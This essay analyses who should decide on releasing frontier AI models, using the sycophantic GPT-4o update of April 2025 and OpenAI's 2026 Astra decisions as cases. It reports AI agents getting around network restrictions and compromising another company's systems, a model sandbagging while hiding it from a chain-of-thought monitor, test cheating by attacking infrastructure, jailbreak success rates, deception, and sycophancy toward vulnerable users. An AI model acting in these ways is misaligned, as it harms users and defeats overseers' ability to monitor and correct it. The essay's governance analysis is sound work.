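# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is released: experts, markets or stakeholder votes

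## What a release decision is and how to judge who should make it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A release decision is the choice to release such a model, limit who may use it, delay it or withhold it. The company that trained the model usually makes this choice. For example, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor results in safety tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Other candidates are outside experts or a regulator, forecasters or a market, and the people the model will affect. Which of them would decide best depends on exactly what they would be deciding.

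### What a company can release, and what it can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for release on a six-level scale, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose every component anyone can download. Four forms of release matter most here, the last of which concerns a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output.

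| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and software agents | It can shut the model down |
| Limited access | Chosen partners, usually through the company's servers | It can cut off a partner, or change or withdraw the model |
| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms, through an app or a programming interface | It can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once |
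| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Almost nothing, because copies remain in other hands |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still update it or shut it down after release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers because the developer can then update or shut down every running copy with little disruption if a problem appears. The developer can also do this, at greater commercial cost, after a general release such as that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on September 3, 2026. Withdrawing a model prevents further use but does not undo earlier harm, such as damage to a hospital network that someone attacked with the model's help.

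Open weights, by contrast, cannot be fully withdrawn once released. Hosting sites can delete the files, which deters casual misusers, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful training examples can also undo a model's safety training. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its own open-weight model to run more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post also quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

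A company that keeps its weights private today can still publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published. That is the main argument for staged release, which means giving access first to a small group and widening it as evidence comes in. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between the steps. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese company Z.AI, describe how its model GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a broader group of users, and only then out as downloadable weights. A leak can cut this process short. Solaiman recounts that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its hosted release began in 2022.

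A model can do damage outside the company that built it before anyone has decided to release it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, an episode that *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length. Internal use looks like the safest option in the table, and it gets the least scrutiny. Companies often run their most advanced systems in-house first, and outsiders know very little about how they decide to do so, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

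### Fact, value and authority

Each release decision combines three questions. The first is how likely the model is to cause harm, which is a question of fact even if nobody knows the answer. The second is how much risk is acceptable for the benefit, which is a question of value. The third is who is accountable for the result, which is a question of authority that neither good forecasts nor good values settle.

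Whether to release a model depends on both facts and values, which simple arithmetic can separate. Let p be the probability that a release causes some serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit of releasing, measured on the same scale. Releasing is worthwhile if B is greater than p × H, which is the same as p being below B/H. Suppose two people agree that p is 0.5%. One thinks the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit, so her limit is 1% and she would release. The other thinks it would be 1,000 times as large, so his limit is 0.1% and he would withhold. They disagree only about how much the harm matters relative to the benefit, and an expert on models cannot settle that.

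Reversibility lowers H. If the company can withdraw a model at the first sign of trouble, the harm is smaller and the same p is easier to accept. This is why Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open weights than for a hosted model of equal ability.

Older industries put their risk limits in writing, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys these rules. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the highest probability that authorities accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and the industry. Part of that gap exists because the rules cover different things, but a regulator could not determine by measurement which end of the range is right.

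The factual question is harder to answer for AI than for aviation. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates rest on models and expert judgment. The knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues therefore advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds are the core of most companies' safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before release. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies apply the thresholds unevenly and often include no margin for error.

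Fixing a limit in advance is also meant to stop a company from measuring the risk first and then deciding whether it is acceptable, when it has a strong incentive to say yes. But the company may then be tempted to underestimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues concede that risk thresholds reward low estimates. A value judgment about how much risk is acceptable can therefore distort the factual estimate of that risk, unless someone else checks it.

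Aviation also differs from frontier AI in who has authority, because the Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability from accountability, which matters for any body that might take over this job for AI. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision. Accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a correction, a change in the institution, a penalty or some other consequence.

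### Four ways of deciding

An internal safety board is a group within a company, or on its board of directors, that reviews releases and may delay them. An external expert panel is a group of specialists outside the company who advise on a release or decide it. This category includes regulators with the power to refuse a release. A forecasting aggregate is a single probability that combines many people's forecasts, either by averaging them or through a prediction market. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the contract price serves as the probability. A stakeholder vote is a ballot of people who are affected by a decision or hold a share in the organisation.

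These bodies are suited to different questions. A forecast estimates p but not B/H. Voters can express how much risk they will accept, but most have no way to estimate p. Experts can assess the facts, but when asked whether a product "should" go ahead, they start making value judgments without noticing. A proposal called futarchy explicitly divides the work. People vote on the goal, and the prices in a set of prediction markets, one for each option, determine the means. An internal board handles all three questions at once, which is fast but makes it hard for outsiders to distinguish its estimate of the risk from its willingness to accept that risk.

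It also matters whether a body advises or decides. A panel whose advice the company can ignore may be very accurate and change nothing.

### Four criteria, and how to measure them

Accuracy means avoiding two errors: releasing a model that does serious harm, and holding back one that would not have. For yes-or-no decisions, one can in principle count these errors. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. A lower average score means a better forecaster.

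Manipulability is how easily someone with an interest in the outcome can change the decision. In a market or a token-weighted vote (a vote in a crypto organisation in which each tradable token counts as one vote), it can be measured as the money needed to push the price past the threshold that decides the outcome, or to buy or borrow enough tokens to win. Boards and panels have no such price, so one has to look at who appoints and pays their members and who writes the evidence they read. For a supervisor inside an AI company, Rosenbacke and colleagues reduce this to who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

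The same paper sets a test of accountability that an outsider can apply. A company should be able to name the person who owned the decision, give the date the arrangement came into force, provide a number that someone else can check, and cite a case in which somebody used or tested the power to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the best number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of stops is misleading, because a high count may mean that the board is watchful or that sloppy earlier work leaves it a great deal to catch.

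Speed should be measured in two ways. The first is how long an outside review takes, compared with the time the company took to build the model. The second is how long it takes someone to act after the first warning sign. The second matters more, since a body that decides on releases in a day is still slow if it needs two months to notice that it was wrong. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

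### The outcomes nobody sees

Of these four, accuracy is the one everybody wants to know and the hardest to measure. People can see the mistake when a company releases a model that causes harm, but nobody finds out what would have happened if a withheld model had been released.

Two boards can have identical public records even if one is excellent and the other has prevented no serious harm. Suppose each board reviews 100 models, holds back 20 and releases 80, and two of the released models do serious harm. Of the 20 models the first board held back, 18 would also have done serious harm. The second board's 20 were all harmless, so it only blocked good products.

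Released models are also less informative than they look, because the harms that matter most are rare. If each release carried a 3% risk of catastrophe, 100 releases would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence against a level of risk that few people would accept.

This blindness pushes different bodies towards different errors. A regulator gets blamed for the harm it let through and rarely for the benefit it prevented, so it will probably err towards refusal. A company loses sales as soon as it delays, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on others, so it will probably err towards release. Scoring decision-makers only on visible outcomes encourages behaviour like that of the surgeon Rosenbacke and colleagues mention, who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

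One partial remedy is to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Another is to release the model in stages, so that some outcomes that would otherwise go unseen can be observed at a smaller scale. Testing before release also helps, although Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

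### When many judges are better than one

Outcomes are hard to observe, but we may be able to infer something about a group's accuracy from its makeup. The classic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer and several judges vote on it independently, each with the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy falls toward zero.

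If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. This is the combined chance that three, four or all five of them are right. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, because there are ten ways to pick the three. The chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and the chance of all five is 0.7⁵ = 0.168. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than any one judge.

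This argument depends mostly on the judges being independent, which is hard to achieve in release decisions because they usually read the same test results, often from the company that wants to release the model. Suppose those results are sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%, and that each judge is right 80% of the time with sound results and 30% of the time with misleading ones. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of five is now right only about 79% of the time, and even a panel of thousands could not get above 80%, because a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong decision when the results are misleading. Once a panel is large enough, a second source of evidence would improve its accuracy more than any number of extra judges.

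Shared incentives cause a different problem, because majority voting can amplify the voters' bias as well as their knowledge. Five executives whose bonuses depend on the launch might lean towards yes, so that each judges a safe model correctly 90% of the time but a dangerous one only 40% of the time. By majority vote, they would pass a safe model 99% of the time but stop a dangerous one only 32% of the time, less often than any one of them would alone.

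Choosing a voting rule requires a value judgment about how to weigh releasing a dangerous model against blocking a safe one. With five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, a simple majority lets a dangerous model through in 16% of cases and blocks a safe one equally often. If a single no is enough to stop a launch, as in the roll call before a rocket takes off, a dangerous model gets through only 0.2% of the time, but the panel also blocks 83% of safe ones. That could be a fair trade for a model released with open weights, but it would be absurd for a modest update to a hosted model.

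### The main positions

One argument for letting companies decide is that developers are the people most likely to understand their own system, as Solaiman grants, and can act within hours. Solaiman also gives the standard reply that understanding a system is different from understanding its effects on society, which takes a range of expertise that one organisation seldom has. Companies also have a financial interest in the decision. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but should never have been the one to make it, because every company gains by having the best model on the market and a rival may exploit any delay.

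The view that only a public authority is legitimate is mostly a claim about value and authority. The risks fall on people who never dealt with the company, and a firm has no mandate to decide how much danger strangers should live with. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the limits, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators rather than developers decide who gets which level of access. Legitimacy does not guarantee competence, however. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator had left checks on the aircraft to Boeing itself and 346 people died in two crashes. A government's authority also ends at its border, but people can download a model file across borders.

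The argument for prices goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among many people and that prices combine it without anyone having to collect it. A prediction market uses prices in this way to estimate p. An engineer, a biologist and a security researcher can each trade on what they know, and they lose money if they are wrong. This works only for events that someone can later verify, and it can't determine what risk is worth taking. It also works poorly for global catastrophes, because a trader who correctly predicts one may be unable to spend the winnings.

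The last criterion is consent. A patient may refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends, and arguably a population that will bear the risks of a new model should have the same right. Solaiman observes that the people AI affects most rarely work at large technology companies, and wants them to have the power to shape these systems or to opt out. But nobody can opt out of an engineered epidemic, and a majority vote binds the minority who voted no, so a vote is at best a substitute for consent. The public need not vote on each model, however. When the US nuclear regulator set its safety goals in 1983, it consulted the public on the acceptable level of risk and left the technical decisions to engineers.

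## User ratings against expert testers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Some of the company's expert testers had felt before the launch that something was off, but the users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. Companies rarely publish such disagreements, so the case is useful for comparing expert judgment with popular approval, even though it involves a modest update to a hosted model that the company could withdraw.

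### How the update passed review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that ChatGPT updates went through at the time. Offline evaluations tested a candidate on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat quality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help. Experienced staff also talked with the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. It looked at how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product.

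The offline results for the April update generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tried a handful of candidates on users and that one, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

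In the vibe check, some testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these unquantified impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well on other tests. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users started complaining almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Other exchanges were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated the user on speaking the truth. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it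 started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the ratings missed the problem

The ratings had also helped train the model. In the last stage of training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so the training encouraged agreement along with quality. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

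The A/B test then measured much the same thing as the user ratings used in training. Suppose a user's rating is the sum of how helpful an answer is and how pleasant it is to hear. An update that lowers helpfulness by 1 point and raises pleasantness by 3 will raise ratings by 2. Training on ratings pushes the model towards such a change, and the change will pass an A/B test that measures ratings. A test with ten times as many users would only measure the 2-point gain more precisely. Picking the best-rated of several candidates makes the problem worse, since the most flattering one has an advantage.

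Besides training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. The ratings have some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they could not serve as an independent check on a model that OpenAI had partly trained to earn them. The testers who talked with the model were a second source of evidence.

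OpenAI could also have measured sycophancy directly. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic had built a test for the problem in 2022. OpenAI was researching related issues, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but its launch review had no sycophancy test, so the good offline scores were not evidence that the model was free of sycophancy.

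### What the testers caught and what they missed

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

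Both accounts could be true if the concern never made it into the formal test results, but they differ on how clear the warning was. In OpenAI's version, the experts noticed a symptom without naming the problem, and a manager could reasonably have been unsure how to act on it. In the reporters' version, the experts had named the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures. The developer Simon Willison (2025) drew a similar conclusion from OpenAI's account alone in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows its title from OpenAI's. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

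One correct hunch doesn't show that the testers were accurate in general. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

The expert testers may also have missed an earlier case of sycophancy. The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG, because OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters mention any objection from testers before GG's release.

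OpenAI dealt with HH in under a week, but its response looks slower when measured from the first warning sign. In March, Altman had begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A less validating default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August, about five months later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so these cases are better evidence about months of validating chatbots than about this one launch.

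### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

Rolling back the update did not solve the underlying problem. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a full fix would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review, give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates first on volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and publish known limitations with each update. Its most important promise was to treat behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

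OpenAI kept its promise on testing at the next major release. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its August model, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of conversations, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This was a better use of A/B testing because it measured the unwanted behaviour instead of whether people liked it. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced both the training reward and the published results, part of the improvement may only reflect the model learning to satisfy that grader.

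Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

The later record is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) has no sycophancy score, but reports results from new tests of how the models handle mental health crises and emotional reliance. On these deliberately difficult conversations, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable answers about mental health 88.3% of the time, down from 94.4% for the version it replaced, and about emotional reliance 94.5% of the time, down from 98.6%. Early A/B results suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional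 reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep investigating.

That does not clearly break the promise, since the new model still did better than the August version and OpenAI had not said how large a decline would block a launch. But the commercial pressure that favoured HH remained. In October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

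A closer parallel to April 2025 came in March 2026, when OpenAI again launched a model despite a warning from one kind of test, after reassuring results from live users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, on offline tests about self-harm. It scored 88.4% on the standard test, against 93.6% for its predecessor, according to figures OpenAI published in May. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers, so OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

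This time the live test measured harm, but small tests are bad at detecting rare harms, as OpenAI had acknowledged when it released GPT-5.1. Suppose the old model averages one harmful answer per 10,000, the new one averages two, and the test collects 10,000 answers from each. There is about a 39% chance that the new model will give no more harmful answers in the test than the old one.

OpenAI has since added a way to test a new model on real conversations without exposing users to it. For GPT-5.5, the company took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). It estimated, for example, that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers might break its harassment policy, but warned that such estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access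 partners, which resembles the promised alpha phase.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports on simulated long conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, but its safety sections again give no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately. By September, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had introduced evaluations of whether a model behaves as intended, and these could block even internal use.

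OpenAI has clearly widened its testing, but it is less clear whether a tester's unease can now stop a launch. In July 2025 Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes, and asked who was accountable for authorising the April update. OpenAI's own account attributes the decision only to "we". OpenAI has since published many numbers in its system cards, but outsiders could reproduce few of them.

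### How far the case counts against popular choice

OpenAI's staff decided to release the update. The users in the A/B test had no say in that decision, so the episode does not show that ordinary users should be excluded from release decisions. They were using a chatbot, and OpenAI recorded whether they liked its answers and came back. Nobody asked them whether the update was safe enough for hundreds of millions of other people, and they made no forecasts that could later be scored. Their clicks measured at most part of the benefit of releasing the model, not the probability or size of the harm.

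Users also helped to correct the mistake, as their public complaints helped to establish within two days what the offline evaluations had missed. The most vocal users are not a representative sample, but they could compare the responses they received, which the A/B test made difficult. Someone who receives a compliment may take it at face value, but see it differently when thousands of people post the same compliment online.

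But some evidence counts against popular choice. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. They were still attached to GPT-4o after months of public criticism of sycophantic chatbots, so better-informed voters might still have chosen a flattering model.

A majority can also overlook a small group at high risk. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 participants would include about seven of them. Even if all seven objected, the average would barely move, and some might give very high ratings to a chatbot that confirmed their delusions. An average across topics can likewise hide a high rate of problems in one topic. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for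 personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

A deliberate vote could address some of these problems by telling people about the risks and asking what they would accept on behalf of others. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, which would be different from counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

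For dangerous capabilities, user ratings would be even less informative than they were here. Flattery mostly harms the person who receives it, who may eventually notice and complain. Someone who gets useful help with a cyberattack has good reason to rate the answer highly, and the people under attack do not take part in the test.

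## Internal safety boards: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

Under OpenAI's formal review process for dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses the model, the company's leadership decides whether to release it, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt the release. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, released it, cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of these decisions were costly and look careful, but it is hard to tell how much the committee influenced them.

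### Who can stop a release

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do AI research). Its capability thresholds are High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

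A staff body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee originally had much less power than it has now. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so he was helping to supervise his own decisions. Four months later, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman was leaving and that the committee would be able to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

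The committee has held its present position since October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware permitted the change on conditions detailed in Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. It oversees safety and security at the company and can require the company to make changes or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. When deciding on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

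According to Fortune (2025), the four-member committee could stop a model because it might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, or because it was a badly designed chatbot that would hurt people's mental health. Its remit would therefore also cover an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed models. He said the company had never pushed back.

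This testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript, shows that the committee is more than a formality. But its critics could not find out when or why it had asked for the delays, so it only partly passes Rosenbacke and colleagues' test of accountability. The committee has a named chair and a dated mandate, and the testimony says it made two formal requests for delay. Outsiders cannot check that number or learn whether OpenAI changed either model as a result. Without knowing how many reviews the committee conducted, they also cannot judge whether two requests is many or few.

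The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because the company may respect the committee, or the committee may only ask for delays the company finds easy to accept. A disagreement between the two about an important launch would be a better test. Kolter testified about three months before OpenAI raised the alarm about GPT-6 Astra, so neither of his two examples was part of that slowdown.

### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks from warning to release

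In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. It said it would test the model further, pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the July 2026 security incident. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

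On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a web browser and supervised it without offering any ideas, according to the system card. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take over a well-protected operating system.

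OpenAI could have defended a lower rating. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Koessler and colleagues had warned that thresholds tempt companies to underestimate risk, but OpenAI chose the higher rating. The rating did not prevent Astra's release, which came two days later.

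OpenAI released Astra but staged access to its advanced cybersecurity capability. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for such work, while other users got a version that was supposed to refuse it. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

Refusals are only a partial safeguard. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the model refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). OpenAI therefore needs its other layers of protection, which include automated filters, a stricter version of the model for suspicious accounts, and monitors that can stop a task.

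The company concluded that these safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership made the value judgment that the remaining risk was small enough, on behalf of everyone whose systems might be attacked. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), a voluntary federal review had produced no requests for changes.

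### What the deciders knew about their own tests

OpenAI watches for misconduct partly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that this had become harder, because Astra could control what it wrote there better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. That should have made OpenAI's leadership less sure of the rest of the evidence.

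In one experiment, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time, but caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The staff group, the leadership and the committee all rely on test results, so a model that can hide its abilities can mislead all three.

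OpenAI answered that Astra had hidden its abilities only when told to, and that it seemed less likely than its predecessor to break rules on its own. For example, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had built the test around a failure it already knew about. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported later that month that Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

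### Who made the decision on GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The passage describing this decision does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, which may have reviewed the launch and had no objection, or may have caused some of the delay.

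Responsibility for the earlier steps is less clear. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI uses "we" for the decisions to delay the model, restart training and rate the model as Critical. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the rating probably began with that group. Neither OpenAI's post nor Axios's August report identifies the body that ordered the slowdown.

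If the committee forced the slowdown, the agreements with California and Delaware worked, and other companies might copy them. If the leadership chose it freely, the slowdown is evidence about the judgment of a few executives in August 2026, and their successors might choose differently.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Either fault is easier to manage alone, since people have a chance to correct a model that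 oversteps but reports it honestly.

Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the difficulty of setting such a bar, describing a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into friction. A model that gives up at every obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that always works around obstacles will sometimes bypass a rule. Tests can show where a model falls between these extremes, but someone still has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety.

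Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and doesn't say who inside OpenAI made it. The safety staff could have rejected the model before it reached the leadership, the leadership could have cancelled it on their advice, or the committee could have blocked it. If staff usually stop bad models early, the committee's count of formal delays will make OpenAI look less cautious than it is.

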